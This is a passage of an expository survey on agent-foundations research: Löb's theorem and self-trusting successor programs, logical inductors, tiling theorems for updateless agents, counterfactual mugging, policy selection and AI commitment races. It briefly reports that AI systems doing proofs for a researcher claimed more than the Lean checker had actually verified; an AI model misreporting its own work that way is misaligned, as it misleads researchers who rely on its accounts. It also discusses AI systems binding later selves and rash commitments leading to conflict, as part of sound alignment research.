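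A program is *good* if, in every chain of accepted successors that starts with it, every program takes the chocolate. In a natural design, the program takes the chocolate and accepts a successor only if its axioms prove that the successor is good. Anyone who trusts the axioms can see that this program is good, but the program can't accept a copy of itself. To do so, it would have to prove that every program its axioms prove to be good really is good. Some programs refuse the chocolate and so are not good, which means it would have to prove that its axioms never prove those programs to be good. By Löb's theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove this about itself.

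In Payor's revised definition, a program is good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good in the same sense. To accept a copy of itself, the program has to prove that whenever it accepts a successor, its axioms prove that the successor is good. This proof is trivial because the program accepts only successors that its axioms prove are good. It has to show only that a proof will exist whenever it's needed, whereas the earlier program tried to show that all future proofs would be correct.

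The revised program accepts the original program and everything the original accepted. It still rejects some harmless successors, such as a program that acts when it has a proof *that a proof exists*, because getting from there to an actual proof requires the kind of trust that Löb's theorem rules out. Payor calls the solution brittle and says someone had suggested the idea 13 years earlier.

A more serious problem than the brittleness is that the program has established only that its later self will have a proof, not that the proof's conclusion will be true. Payor and his readers can take that further step because they trust the axioms from outside the program. The program can't take it, so the safety standard it meets is one that was rewritten to leave that step out.

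A reader of Payor's post suggested settling for high probability instead. If the chance that a program fails to pass on its good behaviour is 1 per cent in the first generation and halves in each later one, the chain has at least a 98 per cent chance of never failing. If the failure chance stayed at 1 per cent, the chain would have only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 generations.

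### Trust without grounds

An agent could avoid the Löbian obstacle by assuming that its later self will do the right thing, but it then risks the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent needs to press a button once, on any day. On Monday it reasons that it needn't press the button because its later self has the same goal and will press it. It reasons the same way every day after that, so it never presses the button.

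This agent isn't tempted by anything, and its goal never changes. Each self is confident that the button will be pressed only because it expects the next self to act. Nothing the agent observes will correct this belief, because on any given day a later self might still press the button. Demski and Garrabrant describe such agents as consistent but unsound.

A small change to Payor's example leads to this problem. Suppose it's enough for one program in the chain to take the chocolate, and call a program good if it takes the chocolate or hands over to a successor that is provably good. Now consider a program that always hands over to an exact copy of itself. If the axioms prove that it's good, then its successor is provably good, so it's good. By Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore prove that it's good. Every program in the chain is provably good, but none ever takes the chocolate. Payor's version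 avoids this because each program has to take the chocolate itself before it hands over.

An agent deciding how long to think can make the same mistake if it simply trusts its later self to stop at a sensible time. A deadline fixes this, as it does for the agent that always looks an hour ahead, because the self that reaches the deadline can't pass the decision on. Its earlier selves then have a reason to expect that the agent will eventually act.

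Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a successful theory has to avoid both problems, which leaves few options. An agent that trusts its later self because it trusts the output of its own reasoning is inconsistent, and an agent that trusts its later self for no reason may put things off forever. The results they knew of in 2019 covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that look for an acceptable act instead of the best one.

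### What a logical inductor expects of its later beliefs

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that programs which cooperate on the basis of proofs distinguish only between statements they have proved within their budget and statements they haven't. The logical inductor, an algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues devised, instead assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, which makes a more modest kind of self-trust possible.

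The algorithm works like a stock market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it's false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30 per cent. A slow process of deduction publishes new theorems every day, and simple programs trade shares at the current prices. The prices meet the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

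To find such prices, the algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one large trader. It limits each trader's losses with a budget and gives less weight to traders further down its list. On each day n, it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, however the mathematics turns out. The total gain over all days therefore stays below one dollar.

This explains why the inductor comes to trust its later beliefs. Suppose it often priced claims of some recognizable kind at 30 cents when a simple program could predict that they would cost 60 cents a month later. The program could make unlimited profit by repeatedly buying these claims and selling them a month later. The criterion rules that out, so in the long run today's price has to match the price the inductor expects later. This is a version of van Fraassen's Weak Reflection Principle for changes of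 belief that come from thinking.

The self-trust theorem goes further. Roughly, for a claim φ and a probability p,

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero". If the inductor supposes that it will later be more than 95 per cent sure of a claim, then on that supposition it's at least 95 per cent sure now, even if it currently thinks the claim unlikely. Dorst's Trust principle has the same form. A companion theorem covers estimates of quantities, such as the value of a bundle of goods, which brings the inductor close to Total Trust.

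Some self-referring claims have to be exceptions. One example is "my later probability for this claim will be below 0.5". If the later probability turns out to be 0.5 or more, the claim is false, so on that supposition the inductor should give it a probability of zero, not at least 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues allow for this by blurring the threshold p, so that later probabilities just above it count only in part. The inductor's probabilities for such claims settle so close to 0.5 that no efficient trader can tell which side they will fall on. The inductor can therefore trust its later beliefs in general and still expect to do better than them on paradoxical claims.

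The inductor treats the axioms of arithmetic similarly. For any computable limit on proof length, it learns to be nearly certain that no proof within the limit leads to a contradiction, but it never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent. As in Payor's solution, the agent settles for a guarantee about each proof it might encounter instead of one about all proofs.

This has two important limits for an agent that doubts its later self. The first is that the guarantees hold only in the long run. They don't bound the error on any particular day, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on how quickly it shrinks are poor. The inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Payor notes that the theory guarantees only that arbitrary distortions remain finite over an infinite future, which gives little assurance to someone who must choose a plan within days.

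The theorem also concerns only beliefs, not goals. Suppose the inductor learns that its later self will be more than 90 per cent sure that plan A wins. By the theorem, it should now be at least 90 per cent sure too, ignoring the small error. This holds whether or not the later self shares its goals. A later self with the same goals will take plan A, which is worth at least 8, but one with opposite goals will take plan B, which is worth −8 at best.

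### Having no wish to change one's later self

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, deal with choices as well as beliefs. They start from Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, and look for conditions under which an agent that maximizes expected utility would choose not to modify its later selves. As before, an agent trusts a later self if it doesn't want to modify it, but here only the modifications in a particular available set count. A design tiles if earlier selves trust later ones.

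Even sensible designs can fail to tile. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an agent that doesn't fully trust its own ratings of acts. To guard against choosing an act it has badly overrated, it picks at random from the top tenth of a set of acts whose ratings are off by at most 0.05 on average. It then overrates its choice by at most 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 on average. But by the agent's own ratings, a later self that took the top act would do better, so the agent has no special reason to keep this precaution when it modifies itself.

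In *Understanding Trust*, an agent has a policy that assigns an action to every situation it might face. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force the policy to respond to another situation in a certain way. Each self-modifying action has a harmless counterpart that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot could pretend to rewire its circuits with a soldering iron.

The theorems are about *updateless* agents, which respond to their present situation with the action that was best according to their earlier beliefs. A UDT 1.1 agent chooses its whole policy at once. An agent using the older UDT 1.0 chooses the best action for one situation at a time, and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture.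 If it thinks its other choice will be green with probability g, it values green at 10g and red at 5(1 − g), so it presses red whenever g is below 1/3. If g is that low at both presses, the agent gets $5 instead of $10.

Theorem 1 shows that an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof needs only one assumption, *Policy Fairness*, which is that a policy's value depends only on how the agent ends up behaving, not on whether it modified itself along the way. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, and so is worth just as much. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes the whole policy, so there is no later self whose thinking the agent has to trust.

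**Theorem 2** covers UDT 1.0. It assumes Policy Fairness and *Policy Coordination*, which says that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, the agent rates each of that policy's actions at least as highly as the action it would actually take. This rules out the trap with the buttons. Suppose the agent preferred to modify itself. By Policy Fairness, the policy with the same behaviour and no modification would be just as good overall. By Policy Coordination, the agent would then rate that policy's action in the present situation at least as highly as modifying itself, which contradicts the preference. Here the agent has later selves to trust, but Demski and colleagues object that it trusts them only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

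**Theorem 3** replaces this with five narrower assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A modification fixes the response to one other situation and can't force further modifications | Rewriting the whole agent |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Forcing a choice is worth the same as pretending to force it, given that the agent would make that choice anyway | Rewards or penalties for modification itself |
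| Faith in Joint Argmax | "Whichever choice turns out best" is worth at least as much as the best choice the agent can name | Doubt about how good the best choice will be |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the later choice that looks best by itself is also best in combination with its best present action | The trap with the buttons |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose by the same rule, though not what it will choose | Changed goals and distorted judgement |

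The proof compares forcing a later choice with letting the later self choose. In the two-plan example, the agent might consider forcing its later self to take plan A if the claim turns out to be true.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, forcing this choice is worth the same as having the later self make it unforced.
2. That can't be worth more than the best combination of a present action and a later choice that the agent could name.
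3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best such combination is worth no more than acting now and leaving the later self to make whichever choice is best in combination.
4. By Action Coordination, this is also the later choice that looks best by itself.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the later self will make that choice anyway. Forcing it therefore gains nothing.

This theorem comes closest to Vingean reflection. The agent doesn't know what its later self will do, but trusts that self because of the rule it will use.

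### What the agent has to believe already

Demski and colleagues consider Faith in Joint Argmax too strong an assumption. ("Argmax" means the option with the highest value.) An agent could reasonably know in the abstract that the best choice is at least as good as any other. But the assumption also requires the agent to value the best choice at least as highly as it would if it had already worked out which choice that was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean Principle.

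Suppose a chess player works out that committing to a certain knight move now is worth 7. She hasn't worked out her best move, so she values "whatever I choose after thinking" at only 6. She would then rather commit to the knight move now, even though she would play it later anyway unless she found something better. The assumption rules out cases like this by requiring her to value the later choice at 7 or more.

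She may also have good reason to expect her chosen move to be worse than she rated it. Demski and Garrabrant discuss the *optimizer's curse*, in which the option with the highest estimate tends to be worse than estimated. Suppose two moves are both worth 5, and she independently overrates or underrates each by 1 with equal probability. If she picks the move she rates highest, then three times in four she picks one that looks worth 6 but is worth 5. She could correct for this with a proper Bayesian estimate, but such estimates are often too hard to compute.

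The assumption also sets no upper limit on how good a player expects her later choice to be, so a player who wildly overestimates it easily meets the assumption and has no wish to interfere. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which an agent trusts its later self, but doesn't show that the trust is deserved. Those conditions concern the agent's subjective expectations, which an agent that trusts itself without grounds, like the one with the button, can also have.

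For an agent that doubts its later self, Knowledge of Decision Procedure is the more important restriction. It requires the agent to be certain that its later self will maximize the same utility, using the same prior probabilities, without mistakes. This assumption is false if the later self might have different goals, bad judgement or a misaligned subprocess. The assumptions therefore exclude any agent that asks whether to think because it has these doubts. Neth's objection to Good's theorem also applies here, since nobody should be certain how they will reason tomorrow.

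A little doubt is enough to break this kind of trust. Let q again be the chance that the later self has opposite goals, so thinking is worth 10 − 20q. If the agent can force the later self to take plan A when the claim is true, an opposed later self does damage only when the claim is false, and thinking is worth 10 − 10q. The agent would therefore want to modify its later self whenever q is above zero. At q = 0.01, the modification raises the value of thinking from 9.8 to 9.9. Acting now is worth only 2, so the agent should think even if it lacks this trust and cannot modify its later self.

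The restriction on modifications is severe too. Demski and colleagues expect that some limit will survive in more realistic theorems, because an agent would never see all the consequences of a permanent change to itself and so can't learn from experience whether the change was wise. The theorem also requires the agent's probabilities to cover its own expectations, which raises problems of self-reference. Demski and colleagues hope to address these problems with a modified form of logical induction, but that requires a satisfactory account of what it means to be updateless about the results of one's own thinking.

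A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to relax the assumptions. It notes that if the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, it can gain at most ε by modifying itself. This follows directly from the proof above. For the chess player, ε is 1, so she would not bind her later self if the binding itself reduced her payoff by more than 1. The manuscript also claims that, under further conditions, the error shrinks to zero on average for agents that learn as in the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues. That argument is much longer, and there is no sign that anyone has reviewed it.

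*Understanding trust project update* (2026) describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, which drops the separate class of self-modifying actions with known, certain effects. Instead, any action has some probability of disrupting the agent's computation. This is closer to the case of an agent deciding whether to think, since reading an argument or starting a search can change how it reasons even if it did not intend to modify itself.

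### When one reasoner should trust another

More recent work considers trust between two separate reasoners. According to MATS, Demski's current project models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and progress in AI as another, and studies when the first should trust the second. The self-trust theorem doesn't cover this case because it depends on traders that can exploit predictable changes in a single market's prices. It doesn't guarantee that one market's prices will agree with another's.

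Dorst and colleagues' results link deferring to an expert's opinions with letting the expert decide. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that such results assume shared values, so they also don't settle whether an agent should trust reasoning it can't predict in detail. An agent may expect an expert with different values to be more accurate and still not want the expert to decide, so the agent has to weigh the expert's better knowledge against the difference in their values.

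*What comes with cheap math*, a 2026 post about Demski's work with Anson Berns, describes an attempt to extend these results to logical inductors. The work gives an abstract criterion for when an inductor is trustworthy. Berns has focused on showing which proposals fail the criterion, and Demski on finding proposals that meet it.

The results are unpublished and their status is uncertain. AI systems did much of the mathematics, and Demski had them verify it in Lean, a program that checks proofs. He hadn't read the Lean proofs or even the theorem statements, and relied on conversations with the AI about whether they matched the claims. Several times, he found large gaps between what the AI claimed and what Lean had verified, and he expects there are more. A proof checker can guarantee that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem means what its reader thinks it means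 or that the assumptions fit the world.

Demski also lists gaps in the model. It sets aside updateless reasoning, covers whether an AI system is given the right aim but not whether the system will pursue it, and ignores self-fulfilling prophecies. If people trust a forecaster who predicts that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. This would improve the forecaster's record even if the bank had been sound. An agent's beliefs about itself can also be self-fulfilling, as when someone fails an interview because she was convinced she would.

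## Deciding early how later thoughts will be used

An agent may want to stop its later self from acting on what it learns, even if it is certain that this later self will share its goals and reason without mistakes. This can happen when someone else's behaviour depends on how the agent would respond to what it learns. Good's theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the choice to learn affects nothing else.

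### A bet on a digit of π

Vladimir Nesov devised a puzzle called *counterfactual mugging*, which originally involved a coin. His *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with a distant digit of π. In this version, with the stakes that Demski and colleagues use, a predictor that is always right about the agent computes the digit. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for 10. If it is odd, the predictor gives the agent 100, but only if the agent would have handed over the 10 had the digit been even. The agent knows all this but hasn't yet computed the digit, and thinks even and odd equally likely.

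| Policy | Digit even | Digit odd | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −10 | 100 | 45 |
| Refuse if asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The earlier self wants to pay. But if the agent computes the digit and finds that it is even, the later self refuses, because paying would lose 10 and gain nothing. An agent that would refuse also gets nothing if the digit is odd. By the earlier self's estimate, computing the digit and then acting on the result therefore gives up 45 in expectation.

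The later self still wants as much money as possible, and its reasoning is correct. It isn't misaligned in the sense used so far, because the earlier self would also refuse if it had the same knowledge. The two selves disagree because the earlier self gives weight to both possible digits, while the later self has ruled one out. In Good's proof, the value of an act in one case doesn't depend on what the agent would have done in another, but here the 100 does.

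An updateless agent pays because it would have wanted to under its earlier beliefs, so it doesn't have to avoid learning the digit. Suppose the same digit also determines which plan wins in the two-plan example, and the agent has to choose a plan before the predictor appears.

| What the agent does | From the plans | From the predictor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes the digit and acts on it in both matters | 10 | 0 | 10 |
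| Resolves to pay, and never computes the digit | 2 | 45 | 47 |
| Resolves to pay, and uses the digit only to choose a plan | 10 | 45 | 55 |

The agent does best if it decides early how it will use the digit and then computes it.

### Could the digit have been different?

Nesov thinks the predictor can work out what the agent would do if a digit of π were even, although the digit, unlike a coin flip, could not have been different. The predictor only has to find the part of the agent's program that checks the digit, replace it with the answer "even", and see what the rest of the program does. This is easy for a distant digit, which affects little else that the agent knows. It would be much harder for a claim such as "1 is even".

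One reader replied that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if a digit were different, because the answer depends on how the predictor edits the program. An agent that knew the editing method could rewrite itself to get the reward. The predictor can avoid this problem by asking instead what the agent would do if *told* that the digit is even, because it can run the agent's program with that message as input.

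*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018), by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, develops the objection for logical inductors, which work as markets of traders. The traders compute digits of π in many ways, and some may disguise their calculations or check them for tampering. The predictor would have to interfere with all of these calculations to make the inductor believe in a false digit.

If the interference fails, the agent can average 50 instead of 45. It refuses to pay when the digit really is even. When the digit really is odd, a request for 10 can come only from the predictor's simulation, so the agent can pay there without losing real money. It then gets 100 if the digit is odd and 0 if it is even. But a similar agent whose beliefs the predictor did alter would refuse in the simulation and get nothing. Diffractor considers the problem unfair because the reward depends on details of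 how the agent thinks. The tiling theorems exclude such problems through their fairness assumptions.

### What an agent can safely learn first

An agent can still learn some things before it chooses a policy. Diffractor gives an example in which the predictor pays the agent 2 if a certain bit is 1 and the agent would have paid 1 had the bit been 0. A clue is equally likely to point to 1 or 0, and it is right 75 per cent of the time. An agent that always pays gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average. One that looks at the clue first, and agrees to pay only if the clue points to 1, gets 0.5 × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1) = 0.625.

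Looking at the clue helps only if the predictor holds it fixed when working out what the agent would have done. If the predictor changes the clue along with the bit, the agent should choose its policy before looking. Diffractor repeats the proof of Good's theorem with policies in place of acts to show that information the predictor holds fixed can never lower the value of the best policy. The agent should therefore learn as much of this information as it can before choosing a policy.

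Demski and colleagues make a similar point with a coin of unknown bias. The stakes are 10 and 100 again, the predictor asks for money on heads, and every bias is equally likely. The agent sees some practice tosses before the one that determines the outcome.

In one version, the predictor considers what the agent would do *after seeing those same tosses*. If the agent now assigns heads probability p, paying is worth 100(1 − p) − 10p, so it should pay only if p is below 10/11. Nine heads in a row bring p to exactly 10/11, and after a tenth the agent should refuse.

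In the other version, the predictor pays 100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the practice tosses it might have seen. Being willing to pay after one particular run of tosses therefore raises the expected prize whatever tosses the agent actually sees. The average gain is 50 times the probability of that particular run, and the average loss is at most 10 times that probability, so the agent should pay even after a hundred heads.

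Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its own calculations similarly, acting on a result unless it has a good reason not to. They don't yet know how to achieve this. It's clear which coin tosses an agent has seen, but much less clear what counts as an observation when its beliefs change through thinking.

### Directing a stronger self

Scott Garrabrant, in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), explains why being updateless about mathematics is much harder than being updateless about coin flips. In the usual models, the agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only facts about the world. Its first self can therefore reason as well as any later one, so it can plan what to do after each possible observation, and later selves can follow the plan without thinking.

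When an agent learns by calculating, its later selves are more capable than the one that made the plan. The earliest self can't store a response to every mathematical discovery, so it has to hand control to a complicated program whose reasoning it doesn't understand. Garrabrant therefore regards the problem as a case of robust delegation, like a person directing a more powerful AI system. The same centre of control has to govern all the selves to prevent conflict between them. It must be simple enough for the weakest self to follow, and the strongest self must still work on its behalf.

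In any case, a full list of policies would be too long to write out. An agent that will learn the answers to ten yes-or-no questions can end up in 1,024 situations. If it has two available acts in each, it has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies, a number with 309 digits. It also has to estimate how good these policies are, and what it learns by estimating them affects what it does.

An observation is *plannable* if the agent could decide in advance how to respond to it. The estimates the agent makes while planning are *unplanned* observations, because it reacts to them without having decided how. The woman with the job offer, for example, can plan her response to every salary the firm might propose. To decide which salaries to refuse, she has to work out how much she wants to leave her old job. If she discovers that she is desperate to leave, that will affect everything else she decides, but she hasn't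 planned how to respond to it. She could have planned for this too, but only by making further estimates.

Demski and colleagues run into the same problem with logical inductors. They treat the agent's entire belief state as its observation, so the agent needs a probability for every belief state it might come to have. But a sentence that lists all the agent's probabilities is longer than any sentence the agent has a probability for. Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat that extends the inductor's beliefs to such sentences. This deals with the length problem, but the agent also needs sensible beliefs about how its policy would affect the possibilities those sentences describe.

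### Policy selection

Demski had earlier proposed a way for a weak reasoner to direct a stronger one without a complete list. He sketched it in *Predictable Exploration* (2017) and developed it in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent runs the same logical inductor for two lengths of time, such as an hour and a hundred hours.

1. The agent runs the inductor for an hour.
2. It considers a set of policies. Each is a program that takes the beliefs the inductor will have after a hundred hours and returns an act.
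3. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to the one-hour beliefs.
4. It runs the inductor for the full hundred hours, gives the resulting beliefs to the policy, and carries out the act.

A policy can be very short and still make use of all the later thinking. "Take the plan that the later beliefs favour" and "pay the predictor regardless of the later beliefs" are each one line long. Without knowing the digit, the one-hour self can see that the first is worth 10 and the second 45.

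The agent also has to try policies at random now and then. Otherwise, it might wrongly believe that a good policy is terrible, never use it, and never discover the mistake. The set of policies has to grow slowly, or the optimizer's curse would lead the agent to pick policies it overrates.

Policy selection makes the agent pay in counterfactual mugging if an hour is too short to compute the digit. It also helps when the agent is cleverer than the predictor. Suppose a closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An open box contains $100. The agent can simulate the predictor to learn what is in the closed box, and whatever it finds, it will then gain $100 by taking both boxes. The predictor can't follow the agent's full reasoning, but it can learn that such agents take both, so it leaves the closed box empty. If the agent instead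 settles its policy in the first hour, and the predictor can follow that hour's reasoning, the agent's best policy is to take only the closed box, because the predictor will foresee this and put in the million.

The agent still doesn't give money to anyone who asks. Suppose a predictor sends a letter demanding payment only if exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster has happened, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. Someone who has just opened the letter may be tempted to pay, because paying would be a sign that the disaster hasn't happened. But from the one-hour perspective, the disaster is equally likely under either policy and a policy of paying only loses money, so the agent chooses not to pay.

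Demski is fairly sure that policy selection fails in another case, although he hadn't checked the argument in detail. A troll blows up a bridge whenever the agent crosses it as one of its random trials, and leaves it alone otherwise. Suppose the agent had a proof that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only as a random trial, so the troll would blow up the bridge. The agent can therefore prove that *if* such a proof exists, crossing does lead to an explosion. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so the agent avoids a bridge it could have crossed safely. Shortening the first run only postpones this, because in Demski's theory the short run grows with the long one and eventually finds the proof.

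Policy selection also commits the agent to whatever policy it chose after the first hour. A good policy might look for better ones and imitate them, but nothing guarantees this. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it solves many problems without explaining how an agent could keep thinking about which policy to use and still agree with its earlier selves. The method works only if the first run has the right length, and he has no principled way to choose that length.

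### The moment of choice

The agent needs to choose its policy before it learns what it wants to ignore, but if it chooses too early, it relies on the inductor's near-arbitrary first beliefs. Running the inductor for less time before choosing lets the agent pay in muggings that involve digits that are easier to compute, but its beliefs will then contain more nonsense.

To see how these dangers trade off in the combined example, suppose that a sensible policy is worth 55 if the agent chooses it before learning the digit and 10 if it chooses it afterwards, and that a foolish policy loses 40.

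| Hours before choosing | Chance that the policy is sensible | Chance that the digit is still unknown | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 32.4 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 28.9 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 14.0 |

The agent should choose after an hour. But to fill in the table, it would need sound beliefs about its own reasoning, which it doesn't have at the start.

Sometimes an agent cannot decide early enough. In one of Demski's examples, someone builds an agent only after checking from its code that it will plant flowers. Planting is a burden to the agent, but it would rather plant than never have existed. Ideally, it would choose its policy before it knew whether it existed. If its first beliefs include a description of itself, or anything it can see, it is already too late to do that.

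As one reader of *Predictable Exploration* summarized the case for choosing early, an agent can decide now to wait, but after waiting it can't go back and decide earlier. "Think for another hour and then choose freely" is one of the policies available now, so an agent that evaluates its policies correctly can't do worse by choosing now. Good's theorem uses the same reasoning, since learning adds options without removing any.

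The argument assumes that the early self can recognize when waiting is best. With the figures above, suppose the early self picks a foolish policy with probability e and otherwise gets 55. Choosing early is then worth 55 − 95e, and waiting until the digit is known is worth about 10. The agent should therefore choose early only if e is below about 0.47, but a very confused early self might estimate e at zero.

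### Facing facts eventually

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* observes that if an agent never abandons its earliest mathematical beliefs, consistency between its selves seems to require it to pay in counterfactual mugging even when the fact in question is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

By 2024, Demski thought that agents should eventually accept what they learn. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a predictor that returns every week, uses the same coin toss each time, and asks for $100. It would have paid $10,000 a week if the coin had landed the other way. By the agent's original beliefs, each week's bet is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays forever. After two years, it has given up $10,400 for a possibility it has long known to be false. Demski expects many readers who would pay the first time to have doubts by the hundredth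 week, and more so if the bet is on a digit of π.

Updateless agents can also fail to pay when they should. To learn from experience, an agent has to start with a broad range of hypotheses, and some will be bizarre. Suppose it gives a 5 per cent probability to a world of lizards who would pay it 1,000 for being the kind of agent that refuses muggings on Earth. Refusing is then worth 50 on average and paying about 43 (0.95 × 45), so the agent refuses, and it keeps refusing even after seeing plenty of evidence that there are no such lizards. Demski concludes that updateless agents solve puzzles such as counterfactual mugging only if we assume that their early beliefs include no hypotheses like this.

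He considers a rule he calls Eventual Learning, under which the agent stays updateless about each fact for a while and then accepts it. An agent that accepted facts after a year would pay the weekly predictor 52 times and then stop. He doesn't claim the rule is correct, and uses it mainly to show that being updateless can conflict with learning.

The main objection is that the early self would want to change a later self that stops paying. According to the original beliefs, the agent loses an average of $4,950 every week after it stops, so it has a reason to commit itself to paying. Demski replies that this matters only if the original beliefs deserve trust. An agent can expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones without knowing what they will be. He adds that an agent with very broad early beliefs would probably want to modify itself anyway, out of ignorance. When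 he wrote, he knew of no tiling theorem for updateless agents, but he helped prove some the next year.

Demski supports his reply with a thought experiment in which we can build an updateless AI system and have narrowed its starting beliefs to two candidate sets. One set matches our own beliefs, and the other would lead to catastrophe. We would want the system to find out which set is ours and then use it, instead of giving both equal weight forever. Demski thinks people are in a similar position, because they are still working out which starting beliefs they endorse. He has no rule for deciding which discoveries should change those beliefs.

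### Committing before thinking about others

Situations similar to the puzzles with perfect predictors arise in bargaining. Suppose the woman with the job offer works out that she would accept as little as €50,000. A recruiter who can read her well will offer exactly that. She might do better to resolve, before thinking about it, to accept nothing below €60,000. But if the recruiter has just as hastily resolved to offer no more than €55,000, she doesn't get the job, although both would have been happy with any salary between €50,000 and €55,000.

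Daniel Kokotajlo calls this kind of contest a commitment race. *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. To gain this advantage, a driver must commit before learning of the other's commitment, but not necessarily before the other commits. Thinking about the other driver is therefore risky, because a driver who concludes that the other won't swerve has a reason to swerve, and the other may be counting on that. Each is better off committing before thinking too hard, but if both do so, they crash.

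Kokotajlo worries that advanced AI systems could do this with much more at stake. Two of them might resolve early on to punish anyone who makes unfair demands, but use different formulas for a fair division. When they meet years later, each sees the other's demand as unfair, and they go to war. He argues that the race gives such systems a reason to commit before they are capable enough to foresee this outcome. Threats rarely end so badly among people, but he points out that people can't bind themselves by editing their own code. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he had no way to enforce it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem.

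An agent can't escape the race by learning everything and then deciding which parts to use. Others can exploit that decision if it depends on what the agent has learned, and if it doesn't, the agent has fixed its response in advance and is therefore updateless. So the agent has to judge from its present beliefs which knowledge would improve its choices and which would give others power over it. Agents with different beliefs will judge differently, so being updateless doesn't ensure compatible commitments. Becoming more intelligent may not help much, because the other agents are also becoming more intelligent and harder to predict.

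A rash commitment is also a large bet on early beliefs. Someone who bets all their money on each toss of a fair coin, and gets back three times the stake when they win, multiplies their expected wealth by 1.5 with each toss. But after ten tosses, they have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having any money left. Agents that learn first and respond to what others do might outlast those that commit early, but they might also lose much of what they have to agents that exploit their flexibility.

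*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that very capable AI systems could avoid these races, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author still thought the proposal might keep a small clash between commitments from growing into a disaster. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, notes in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) that commitments can also help. Two systems could each commit to cooperating if and only if the other makes the same commitment.

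### Revising a commitment made in ignorance

An agent that commits early may not have thought of something important. Macé, Clifton and Kollin study this problem in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), using a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor that knows what she will do. Alice gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice won't, so she commits to never swerving and expects to get 0.

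Alice hasn't considered that the predictor might be crazy and never swerve. If the chance of this is p, her commitment not to swerve is worth −10p. Swerving whenever the predictor doesn't is worth −1, because a normal predictor will then choose not to swerve. So she should have chosen to swerve if p is above 1/10.

Suppose she first thinks of the possibility of a crazy predictor when she sees the other car coming straight at her. If she is *closed-minded*, she ignores the new idea and keeps her commitment. If she is *open-minded*, she asks what probability she should have given the idea at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. At p = 0.3, the closed-minded policy is worth −3 and the open-minded one −1.

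A normal predictor can exploit this by driving straight at her to make her think of crazy predictors. She then swerves and gets −1, although she would have got 0 against that predictor if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid such exploitation and follow the policy that would have been best from the start. They think it should follow that policy and accept that others will sometimes exploit it.

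This doesn't remove the incentive to commit. Macé and colleagues note that an open-minded agent may still want to become closed-minded if others find a closed-minded agent easier to predict, since that would make its commitments more effective. It may also want this if it expects further thinking to give it beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse.
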